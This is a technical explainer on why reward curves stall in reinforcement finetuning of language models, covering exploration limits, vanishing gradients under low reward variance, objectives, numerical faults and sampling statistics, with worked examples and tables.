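# Telling insufficient exploration from optimisation failure in reinforcement finetuning experiments

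## How reinforcement finetuning learns, and why it can stall

Reinforcement finetuning (RFT) further trains a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model answers a set of prompts, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. Developers use RFT to make models follow instructions, write working code and solve mathematical problems. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought RFT to large language models at scale in 2022. Two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, dominate current practice, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

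In many runs, the reward rises for a while and then stops, or never rises on some prompts. Several different causes produce the same flat curve. The model may almost never produce a good answer, so training has little to reinforce. Or the correct update may itself be close to zero, even when it is computed over every possible answer. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, ran experiments on small models to separate these two causes. Later work has suggested other causes, including the training objective and the hardware's arithmetic.

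### From reward to gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, working one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. An output sampled from this distribution is called a rollout.

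The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a rule, such as one that checks whether the final answer matches a known solution. The expected reward of a prompt is the average reward over all possible outputs, weighted by their probability. When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the success rate p, the probability that a single rollout is correct.

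RFT raises the expected reward by policy gradient, where the "policy" is the model that chooses the outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the policy gradient as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. The update makes the output more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Averaging this product over every possible output, weighted by probability, gives the expected gradient, which is the exact direction in which the expected reward increases fastest.

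Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model can give only three outputs, Sydney with probability 0.7, Melbourne with 0.2 and Canberra with 0.1. Canberra has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, so the expected reward V is 0.1. For a softmax over three logits, the expected gradient on each logit is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward, p × (r − V). The gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for Canberra, 0.7 × (−0.1) = −0.07 for Sydney and 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 for Melbourne. A small step in this direction raises Canberra's probability and lowers Sydney's.

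That sum has too many terms to compute for an ordinary language model, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 possible outputs of only ten tokens. Training algorithms therefore estimate the gradient by sampling a group of rollouts for each prompt and averaging over them. In this example, each group has four rollouts, and a rollout's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If a group contains three Sydneys and one Canberra, the Canberra rollout scores 1 − 0 = 1 and each Sydney scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Dividing by four gives the estimate in the fifth column below.

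| Output | Probability | Reward | Expected gradient | Estimate from three Sydneys and one Canberra | Estimate from a group with no Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 1 | +0.09 | +0.25 | 0 |

A group of four rollouts misses Canberra with probability 0.9^4, about 66%. All four rewards are then equal, so each rollout's comparison is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. Over many groups the estimates average out to the expected gradient, but any single step gives Canberra either no push or one that is nearly three times the expected size or larger.

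The number subtracted from each reward is called the baseline, and the difference is the rollout's advantage. If the baseline does not depend on the output being scored, subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

On a harder prompt, the model might give Canberra a probability of 0.001, Sydney 0.8 and Melbourne 0.199. A group of four rollouts would then contain no Canberra answers 99.6% of the time. The expected gradient on Canberra would also fall to 0.001 × 0.999, about ninety times smaller than before. Ten thousand rollouts would almost certainly include some Canberra answers and give a fair estimate of the gradient, but the gradient would still be tiny.

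In reinforcement learning, exploration is the search for better outputs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that language models usually explore by sampling several completions from the current model, rather than by trying random actions as a robot might. Exploration is therefore insufficient when the samples include too few informative outputs for the gradient estimate to reflect the expected gradient. Optimisation failure means that the reward does not rise even though the gradient information is available.

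### Supervised finetuning, PPO and the group-based methods

Supervised finetuning (SFT) needs no rollouts. The trainer supplies correct outputs, and the algorithm raises their probability by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives them. On the hard version of the toy prompt, a single demonstration of "Canberra" produces a gradient of 0.999 on the Canberra logit, compared with an expected gradient of about 0.001 under RFT. However, Razin and colleagues note that good labelled outputs are expensive and that some human preferences are hard to write down as labels. Many developers therefore run SFT first and then RFT.

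Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes it safer to take several update steps on the same batch of rollouts. It computes the ratio between an output's probability under the current parameters and its probability under the parameters that generated it. Once this ratio moves in the desired direction beyond a set interval around 1, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. PPO takes its baseline from a value function, usually another large network that predicts the reward to come. This adds to PPO's memory requirements, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once.

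Group-based methods drop the value function and use the rollouts for one prompt as each other's baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others, as in the table above. It builds on REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient estimator of this kind. Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to preference training for language models and treated the whole output as one action, because the reward arrives only at the end. In their experiments, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, which already concentrates probability on a few plausible tokens and so makes the estimates less noisy than in older reinforcement learning tasks.

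Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average of the whole group as the baseline, keeps PPO's clipping, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division enlarges the effect of rare successes. One correct rollout among sixteen has an advantage of about 0.94 before the division and 3.9 after it. Without the division, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor. The two methods also share a blind spot. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward gives no gradient, and for G rollouts the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out. (A reader of *DeepSeekMath* should know that "RFT" there stands for rejection sampling finetuning, which is supervised training on the model's own correct outputs.)

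### Five explanations for a flat reward curve

The simplest explanation for a stall is that training produces too few informative samples. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps at 16 rollouts per prompt. When they continued training with 512 rollouts per prompt, its mathematics scores rose again, while a continuation at 16 stayed level and then declined. They conclude that the apparent limits of reinforcement learning sometimes come from insufficient rollouts. The toy example partly supports this. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains no successes 98% of the time, and a group of 512 still contains none 60% of the time.

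Another possibility is that the expected gradient for a prompt is itself near zero. Razin and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the reward standard deviation is small, meaning that the reward barely varies across the outputs the model is likely to give. They call this a vanishing gradient, though the term more often refers to a separate problem, in which signals shrink as they pass back through the layers of a network. Raising the learning rate does not easily fix this, because it scales up the update from the whole batch, and the prompt's contribution stays negligible compared with those of other prompts.

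The objective may also give hard prompts little weight. Raising one prompt's success rate from 0.1% to 1.1% adds as much to expected reward as raising another's from 50% to 51%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares this objective with maximising the logarithm of the success rate p, which multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p. It argues that some limits that people blame on optimisation or sampling come from the choice of objective. For the hard Canberra prompt, the factor of 1,000 raises the expected gradient from about 0.001 to 0.999, the value SFT gives. When success is rare and the reward is 0 or 1, this explanation and the vanishing gradient therefore describe the same small number. They differ when rewards are graded. If every likely output earns the same middling score, the expected gradient vanishes even though the expected reward is not low,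 and weighting prompts by the rarity of success would not obviously help.

Numerical errors and bugs can also flatten the reward curve. Most training systems generate rollouts with one piece of software, tuned for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both use the same weights but round differently, so the distribution that produces the rollouts differs slightly from the one being trained. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that this biases the gradient, and they trace the mismatch to BF16, a number format that keeps 7 bits for the fractional part. Switching to FP16, which keeps 10, almost eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) draw on large runs on Huawei's Ascend chips to warn that small errors in copying weights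 between systems, in precision or in low-level operations can make the reward stagnate, sometimes only after long training. They add that "similar symptoms may arise from different causes". An answer checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format can also flatten the curve.

Finally, the task may be one that the model cannot represent, so that no setting of its parameters would produce good answers. This is hard to show. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that adjusts training settings from phase to phase. The system failed on a molecular design task that requires valid strings in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and the paper concludes that no training strategy can draw out a skill that a 4-billion-parameter base model lacks. But the failed runs are equally consistent with the model having the skill and showing it only once in a million rollouts. *Breaking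 the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) derives a limit that depends only on sampling. Reinforcement learning finds a near-optimal policy efficiently only if the base model already gives the best responses reasonable probability. Otherwise it must search by brute force, with effort that grows exponentially. A model that gives the best responses too little probability might still be able to represent them.

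### If rollouts were unlimited

A thought experiment separates most of these explanations. If every update could draw unlimited rollouts, sampling noise would disappear and each gradient estimate would settle on a fixed value. The explanations differ in what that value is and how it affects the reward.

| Explanation | With unlimited rollouts | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few informative samples | The estimate settles on a useful expected gradient and the reward rises | More rollouts |
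| Expected gradient near zero | The estimate settles on almost nothing and the reward stays nearly flat | Demonstrations, through a phase of SFT |
| Objective gives hard prompts little weight | Easy prompts dominate the update, so the average reward may rise while hard prompts stay put | Another objective |
| Numerical or coding fault | The estimate settles on a wrong value, and the reward may stall or collapse | A bug fix |
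| Task the model cannot represent | The reward rises to the best the parameters allow and stops there; demonstrations do not get past it either | A larger or differently pretrained model |

The experiment needs a qualification for success rates of exactly zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses "dead zone" for problems on which a group of rollouts almost never contains a success, and points out that at exactly zero no amount of sampling helps. A softmax never outputs a true zero, so in principle unlimited rollouts would eventually produce any output. But practical systems can create zeros. Some sampling settings cut off improbable tokens, a length limit excludes any solution longer than the limit, and a broken checker can reject every correct answer. On such prompts, even the free and unlimited version of the run would stay flat, for a reason unrelated to the model's abilities.

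No one can run the experiment on a full-sized model, but a task with only a few possible outputs allows a close approximation, because the experimenter can compute the expected gradient exactly by summing over all of them. Razin and colleagues call this condition perfect exploration.

### Confounds and the choice of remedy

A confound is a second cause that varies with the one under study and could explain the same result. In the Canberra example, cutting the success rate from 0.1 to 0.001 made the samples less informative and also shrank the expected gradient, so a flat curve on the harder prompt would not show which change caused it. Razin and colleagues had the same problem with real data. RFT did worse, relative to SFT, on datasets where more prompts had a small reward standard deviation, but they did not infer a cause from that pattern because the huge output space of a language model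 also makes gradient estimates inaccurate.

The diagnosis matters in practice because the remedies in the table require very different amounts of compute and labour. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts multiplies the sampling for each prompt by 32. If the expected gradient is near zero, the extra samples only estimate that near-zero value more precisely. Demonstrations require people or stronger models to write correct answers, which is wasted work if a larger group would have been enough. Changing the number format takes a few lines of code, according to Qi and colleagues, and more rollouts cannot replace it because averaging over more samples does not remove a bias.

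A remedy that gets learning going may not show why it had stalled. Suppose a short phase of SFT on the hard prompt raises the probability of the correct answer, Canberra, from 0.001 to 0.1, and RFT then starts to work. SFT has made the expected gradient about ninety times larger, but it has also cut the chance that a group of four samples contains no correct answer from 99.6% to 66%. Either change could explain the recovery.

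## Why the gradient vanishes when likely outputs earn the same reward

If nearly all the likely outputs for a prompt earn the same reward, their rewards are close to the average, so the expected gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved a bound on this gradient for models that choose tokens through a softmax, and calculated how much the effect lengthens training in a simple case.

### One prompt with one correct answer

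Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns −1. If the success rate is p, the expected reward V is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Under the formula from the Canberra example, p × (r − V), the gradient for the correct answer's logit is p × (1 − (2p − 1)), or 2p(1 − p). The reward standard deviation is 2√(p(1 − p)), so the gradient equals half its square.

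| Success rate | Expected reward | Reward standard deviation | RFT gradient on the correct logit | SFT gradient on the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | −0.998 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | −0.9998 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The small gradient in the last row is harmless because the model already answers correctly. At a success rate of 0.001, the RFT gradient is just as small, although the model is nearly always wrong. The SFT gradient, 1 − p, is small only when the model is nearly always right.

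The softmax causes this flatness. Training adjusts the logit, not p itself, and the slope of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so a small change in the logit of an improbable answer hardly changes its probability. If training could adjust p directly, the expected reward 2p − 1 would have a slope of 2 everywhere. The SFT gradient passes through the same softmax, but its extra factor of 1/p cancels the small p.

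### The general bound

A language model writes many tokens per output and computes all their logits from shared parameters. Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues covers this case, for rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

‖∇V‖ is the length of the expected gradient for one prompt with respect to all the model's parameters, and L is the output length in tokens. The reward standard deviation s is the square root of the average squared difference between an output's reward and V, with each output weighted by its probability. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives how much each logit changes when each parameter changes, and γ is its largest norm over all positions and partial outputs. For a given γ and L, cutting s by a factor of eight cuts the bound by a factor of four.

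The proof starts by writing the gradient as an average of each output's reward times its score, the direction that makes the output more likely. Under a softmax, each token contributes to the score a one-hot vector for the chosen token minus the vector of the model's probabilities, passed back through the Jacobian. The absolute entries of that difference sum to at most 2, so no output, however rare, can have a score longer than 2Lγ.

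Razin and colleagues then choose a distance c and separate the outputs whose rewards are more than c from V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total probability of these outliers is at most s²/c². Their rewards differ from V by at most 2, so they add at most 4Lγ · s²/c² to the gradient.

The rest of the gradient is what would remain if the outliers earned exactly V. Because of the softmax, this part's gradient with respect to each token's logit is the token's probability times the change in expected reward from choosing it. That change is at most 2c and the probabilities sum to 1, so this part adds at most 2Lγ · c. Setting c to s^(2/3) makes both parts proportional to s^(2/3), with constants of 4 and 2.

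The exponent of 2/3 comes from splitting the sum this way. A shorter argument, which uses V as a baseline and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the gradient to 2Lγ · s. This is always below the bound in Theorem 1 because s cannot exceed 1. An exponent above 1 is not possible in general, because two equally likely answers with slightly different rewards have a gradient of s/2 on the better one's logit. The gradient can still shrink faster in particular cases, such as when successes are rare and it falls as s².

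These two causes of a small s also differ in what a group of rollouts is likely to contain. When two likely answers have nearly equal rewards, almost any group contains both, so increasing the difference between their rewards would enlarge the gradient. When success is rare, most groups contain only failures, which leaves no reward difference to increase.

Theorem 1 shows that a small standard deviation forces a small gradient, but it does not guarantee a large gradient when the standard deviation is large. It also does not give a standard deviation below which training fails. For an output of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.01, it allows a gradient norm of up to 28γ.

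The expected reward does not appear in the bound. Adding a constant to every reward changes the mean but not the standard deviation or the gradient. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 to every kind of summary a model is likely to write, and 1 to a better kind that the model writes with probability 0.001. The expected reward is about 0.5, but the gradient on the better kind is only about 0.0005, a quarter of its size in the example where wrong answers received −1. Looking for stalled prompts only among those with the lowest average rewards would miss this one.

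Razin and colleagues expect the reward's standard deviation to be small mainly when finetuning must reverse an existing behaviour or when the task looks unlike the pretraining text. For example, a model that has learned to continue documents may extend a question instead of answering it, in which case all the likely continuations earn the same low reward.

### Why Adam does not rescue a single prompt

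Theorem 1 concerns one prompt, while a training step combines the gradients of a whole batch. Adam, the standard optimiser for RFT, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients. If one prompt contributes 0.002 to a parameter's gradient and the others contribute 0.2, the division scales both equally, as a higher learning rate would, so their ratio stays at 1 to 100. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that Adam does not solve the problem, and the effect did appear in their classification experiments, which used Adam.

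The argument relies on other prompts having larger gradients on the same parameters. If every prompt had a small reward standard deviation, Adam would enlarge all their exact gradients together, and much of the slowdown would disappear. The same would happen if some parameters affected only one hard prompt. Neither situation is typical in a language model, where prompts share nearly all their parameters, but an experimenter could easily create one by accident in a small test environment. With sampled gradients, Adam would also enlarge the noise.

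### The same effect in PPO and GRPO

PPO replaces the expected reward with a clipped objective, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it directly. However, the distance between PPO's expected gradient and the ordinary one is at most (12Lγ/δ) · TV (Razin and colleagues, Proposition 1). δ is the clipping range, and TV is the total variation distance between the current model and the one that generated the rollouts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of outputs.

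Clipping removes an output from the gradient only after its probability has changed by more than a fraction δ. Such outputs have a combined probability of at most 3TV/δ, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so clipping removes little when the models are close. At the start of each PPO iteration the models are identical, so TV is zero and the PPO gradient equals the gradient without clipping. A prompt whose gradient vanishes without clipping therefore also has a vanishing gradient under PPO.

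The guarantee weakens as an iteration proceeds. With a clipping range of 0.2, a total variation distance of 0.01 adds 0.6Lγ to the bound, about twice the Theorem 1 bound at a standard deviation of 0.01. Razin and colleagues argue that the distance typically stays small throughout training. Their analysis treats the whole output as one action and uses the exact expected reward as the baseline, whereas a real PPO run uses a value network's estimate. They also prove a similar result for the PPO variant that penalises divergence from the earlier model instead of clipping.

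GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation offsets part of the shrinkage. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) analyses this for answers that are either right or wrong, using the exact mean and standard deviation in place of the group's. For a success rate p, the length of the gradient is then √(p(1 − p)) times the distance between the average score of correct outputs and the average score of incorrect ones. Without the division, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the factor would be p(1 − p). GRPO's gradient therefore still vanishes as p approaches zero, but more slowly. At a success rate of 0.001, the division raises the factor from 0.001 to 0.032. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same difference in terms of prompt weights. REINFORCE and RLOO weight every prompt's gradient by 1, GRPO weights it by one over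 the standard deviation, and other objectives favour hard prompts even more.

Mahrooghi and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each prompt's reward standard deviation and chose prompts with high predictions. On a dataset of more than three million mathematics problems, five models trained this way reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. This result does not show how much of the speedup came from larger expected gradients, because prompts with a success rate near one half have the largest standard deviation and are also the least likely to produce groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

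### The older result on near-deterministic policies

Researchers already knew that a softmax policy has a near-zero expected gradient when it puts almost all its probability on one action, even a bad one. The reward then hardly varies because the action hardly varies. Theorem 1 also covers a model that spreads its probability over millions of different outputs, as long as they earn about the same reward. Razin and colleagues consider this wider condition more relevant to language models, which they say rarely put almost all their probability on one output.

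Razin and colleagues describe the wider condition as "yet unnoticed", but earlier papers had come close to identifying it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn 5, 4 and 4. The policy gives the best action a tiny probability of 2ε and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two. Its expected reward is nearly 1 below the best possible, yet its gradient has a norm of at most 3ε. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) proves that the expected gradient is exactly zero if all the probability lies on any number of actions with equal reward. Razin and colleagues added evidence from language tasks and, for networks that generate text token by token, a bound on how fast the gradient shrinks as a model approaches that condition.

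Garg and colleagues showed that once a policy has settled entirely on one action, the usual sampled gradient has zero variance, even if the reward is noisy. The expected gradient is also zero, so training has neither a signal nor random movement that might move the policy away from that action. If the policy instead spreads its probability over many outputs with the same average reward, reward noise still produces updates, but in random directions. Random errors by an answer checker could therefore keep changing a diverse model's parameters without improving it.

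The claim that language models are rarely near-deterministic is more likely to hold at the start of RFT than after long training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes output distributions that become "sharply deterministic" as training progresses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term entropy collapse for the concentration of probability on a limited set of tokens.

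A model can be nearly certain of each token and still produce varied long outputs. If it gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, it produces that exact sequence only about once in 23,000 attempts. But if all its outputs reach the same wrong answer, they earn the same reward, and the expected gradient vanishes even though no single output is likely. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is therefore no substitute for measuring the standard deviation of the reward.

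### How much training time the small gradient costs

A small initial gradient would matter little if it grew quickly. To see how quickly it grows, Razin and colleagues analysed a linear model that assigns one of K labels to each input. The reward is 1 for the correct label and −1 for any other. The inputs are orthonormal (perpendicular vectors of length 1), so training on one does not change the logits for another.

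The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent as the learning rate approaches zero, with time corresponding to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. All the wrong labels start out equally likely and remain so, so the model's state on one input can be described by a single number, μ, which is the correct label's logit minus the logit of any wrong label. With N training inputs, K labels and a success rate of p, μ grows under SFT at a rate of (1 − p) · K/(N(K − 1)). Under RFT the rate is 2p times that, so at a success rate of 0.001, μ grows 500 times more slowly than under SFT.

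The correct label ties for most likely when μ reaches zero. Starting from a negative value μ₀, the time this takes is:

- RFT: N/(2K) · [(K − 1)²(e^(−μ₀) − 1) + 1 − e^(μ₀) − 2(K − 1)μ₀]
- SFT: N/K · [1 − e^(μ₀) − (K − 1)μ₀]

With ten labels, one input and a starting success rate of 0.001, each wrong label has a probability of 0.999/9, or 0.111. So e^(−μ₀) is 0.111/0.001 = 111, and μ₀ is about −4.71. The RFT formula gives (81 × 110 + 0.99 + 84.8)/20, or about 450. The SFT formula gives (0.99 + 42.4)/10, or about 4.3. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 45,000 steps for RFT and 434 for SFT.

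| Starting success rate | Reward standard deviation | RFT time to tie | SFT time to tie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 43 | 2.2 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 450 | 4.3 | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 4,500 | 6.4 | 702 |

Each tenfold cut in the starting success rate multiplies RFT's time by about ten but adds about two units to SFT's. If s is the standard deviation of the reward, RFT takes time of at least order 1/s², while SFT takes at most order ln(1/s). Razin and colleagues call this an exponential separation. Dividing the gradient by the exact standard deviation, as GRPO does approximately, would reduce RFT's times in the last two rows to about 52 and 175.

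Starting from a success rate of 0.001, RFT takes half of the 450 time units to reach 0.002 and about 90% of them to reach 0.01, after which the reward climbs steeply. Someone who stopped the run after 200 units would have seen the expected reward rise only from −0.998 to about −0.996, and could easily conclude that the model could not learn the task.

### Where the calculation stops applying

The linear model leaves out several things that could shorten or lengthen a real plateau. Its orthonormal inputs prevent training on one prompt from helping another. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so progress on easy prompts may raise or lower the success rate on a hard prompt whose own gradient is negligible. Gradient flow also leaves out Adam, which would remove much of RFT's disadvantage in the one-input example because no other prompt affects the parameter updates. The calculation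 uses exact gradients, so it omits the delay from searching for a rare correct answer.

Wrong answers with unequal rewards can create a new plateau during training. Mei and colleagues considered three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The expected gradient is about 0.009 on the best action's logit and 0.038 on the second-best's, so the second-best action's logit initially rises much faster. Once that action dominates, nearly every sample earns 0.9, so the reward standard deviation is small again. Swapping the starting probabilities of the two better actions makes training converge quickly.

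Even a very long plateau eventually ends if the gradient is exact. Mei and colleagues proved that exact policy gradient on a softmax over a fixed set of actions always converges to the best reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, the shortfall after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. If c is 0.001, this bound falls below 0.1 only after ten million steps, though training may get there much sooner. A companion paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), named this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well".

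*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result for language models in general, without assuming a linear network. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance (the squared standard deviation) averaged over the training prompts. When this variance is small, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow rapidly. Cutting the standard deviation tenfold raises this minimum time by a factor of 4.6, compared with about 100 in the linear model. The result still assumes exact gradients and gradient flow. Because v is an average, the result also gives little information about one hard prompt among many easy ones.

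In the same paper, Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They pushed the scores of the reward function that served as the ground truth closer together without changing their order, which reduced the reward variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training on this compressed reward raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models with variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Every run began from the same model, so the comparison is not confounded by differences in how likely the first rollouts were to be good. However, the runs used sampled gradients, so they do not show how the model would have learned from exact ones.

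## What the measurements of an ordinary training run can and cannot show

An ordinary training run estimates a prompt's expected gradient and reward standard deviation from a small group of rollouts, often eight. If every rollout in the group fails, both estimates are zero, whether the model solves the prompt once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

### Ten failures from two different prompts

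Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, and the model solves one prompt with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.000001. If p is the probability of solving a prompt, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), and in a simple softmax the expected gradient on the correct answer's logit is p(1 − p).

| | Success rate 0.01 | Success rate 0.000001 |
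|---|---|---|
| True reward standard deviation | 0.0995 | 0.001 |
| Expected gradient on the correct logit | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that ten rollouts all fail | 90.4% | 99.999% |
| Average number of rollouts to the first success | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With ten rollouts each, both prompts produce only zeros, and so a measured standard deviation of zero, in about nine measurements out of ten. This result changes the odds between the two success rates by a factor of only 1.1. Yet the prompts need different treatment. Five hundred rollouts on the 1% prompt would almost always include a success from which to estimate the gradient. On the one-in-a-million prompt, five hundred rollouts would almost always all fail, and even the exact gradient would be about 10,000 times smaller than on the 1% prompt. With ten rollouts, the 1% prompt looks like a case of vanishing gradient, although much of the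 problem is too little sampling.

On the 1% prompt, the true standard deviation is about 0.1, but the value measured from ten rollouts is also never close to it. For k successes among G rollouts, the measured standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026), so ten rollouts give either 0 or at least 0.3. Averaging the measurements from many such groups gives about 0.03, which is also wrong. Averaging their squares instead gives p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, where p is the true success rate, as Aphale and Liu (2026) show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. Multiplying that average by G/(G − 1) recovers the true variance.

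Graded rewards do not remove the problem. If 99% of a model's outputs score 0.1 and the other 1% score 0.9, the true standard deviation of the reward is 0.08, but a sample of ten rollouts still contains none of the better outputs 90% of the time.

### How often a group carries any signal

With 0/1 rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group of G independent rollouts if they all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^G, or all succeed, which has probability p^G. The chance of an informative group, with both a success and a failure, is therefore:

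1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | 0.05% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 99% of the time gives as few informative groups as one it solves 1% of the time. When G × p is small, the chance of an informative group is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size roughly doubles it. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also derives the average number of rollouts needed to see both outcomes, 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. This is 3 at a success rate of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.01. At 0.01, about 230 rollouts are needed for a 90% chance of seeing both.

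The formula applies to a single prompt, so using a dataset's average success rate in it can give a badly wrong result. If the model solves every prompt 15% of the time, 73% of groups of eight are informative. If it always solves 15% of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is still 15%, but no group is informative.

When every rollout in a group fails, the gradient estimate is zero, which some papers describe as a zero gradient. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that the gradient of the GRPO objective is zero on problems where all the rollouts fail, and attributes such failures to problems beyond the model's "capability upper bound". But the calculation sets the advantages to zero for only one sampled group, and another group for the same prompt might contain a success. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*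 (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the all-fail group more carefully, calling it a "finite-sample pathology" and noting that the expected objective need not be flat. The expected objective is still nearly flat when the success rate is one in a million.

An informative group may still teach the model little. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out in its analysis of noisy GRPO updates that when a group has only one success, the update has a single correct output to learn from. The difference in rewards may also be the result of a grading error. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, 15% of groups in which all eight rollouts are correct will show a difference in rewards. At an error rate of 10%, 57% will. In a group with one such error, GRPO gives the wrongly rejected answer an advantage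 of −2.47 and the seven others +0.35. Graders can also accept wrong answers. On the one-in-a-million prompt, a grader that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand would produce about a thousand false successes for every true one.

### How many failures it takes to bound the success rate

If n independent rollouts all fail, the success rate p is probably not high, but it could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

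| Rollouts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Reward standard deviation at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.44 |
| 32 | 8.9% | 0.29 |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.054 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

For 0/1 rewards the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, and ten failures are compatible with almost any value from 0 to 0.5. Larger tests also leave a wide range. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 times on each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems for RFT. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems, but its success rate on some of these could still be several per cent. Li and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the same collection and had to leave some prompts out of their analysis because the responses were all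 right or all wrong.

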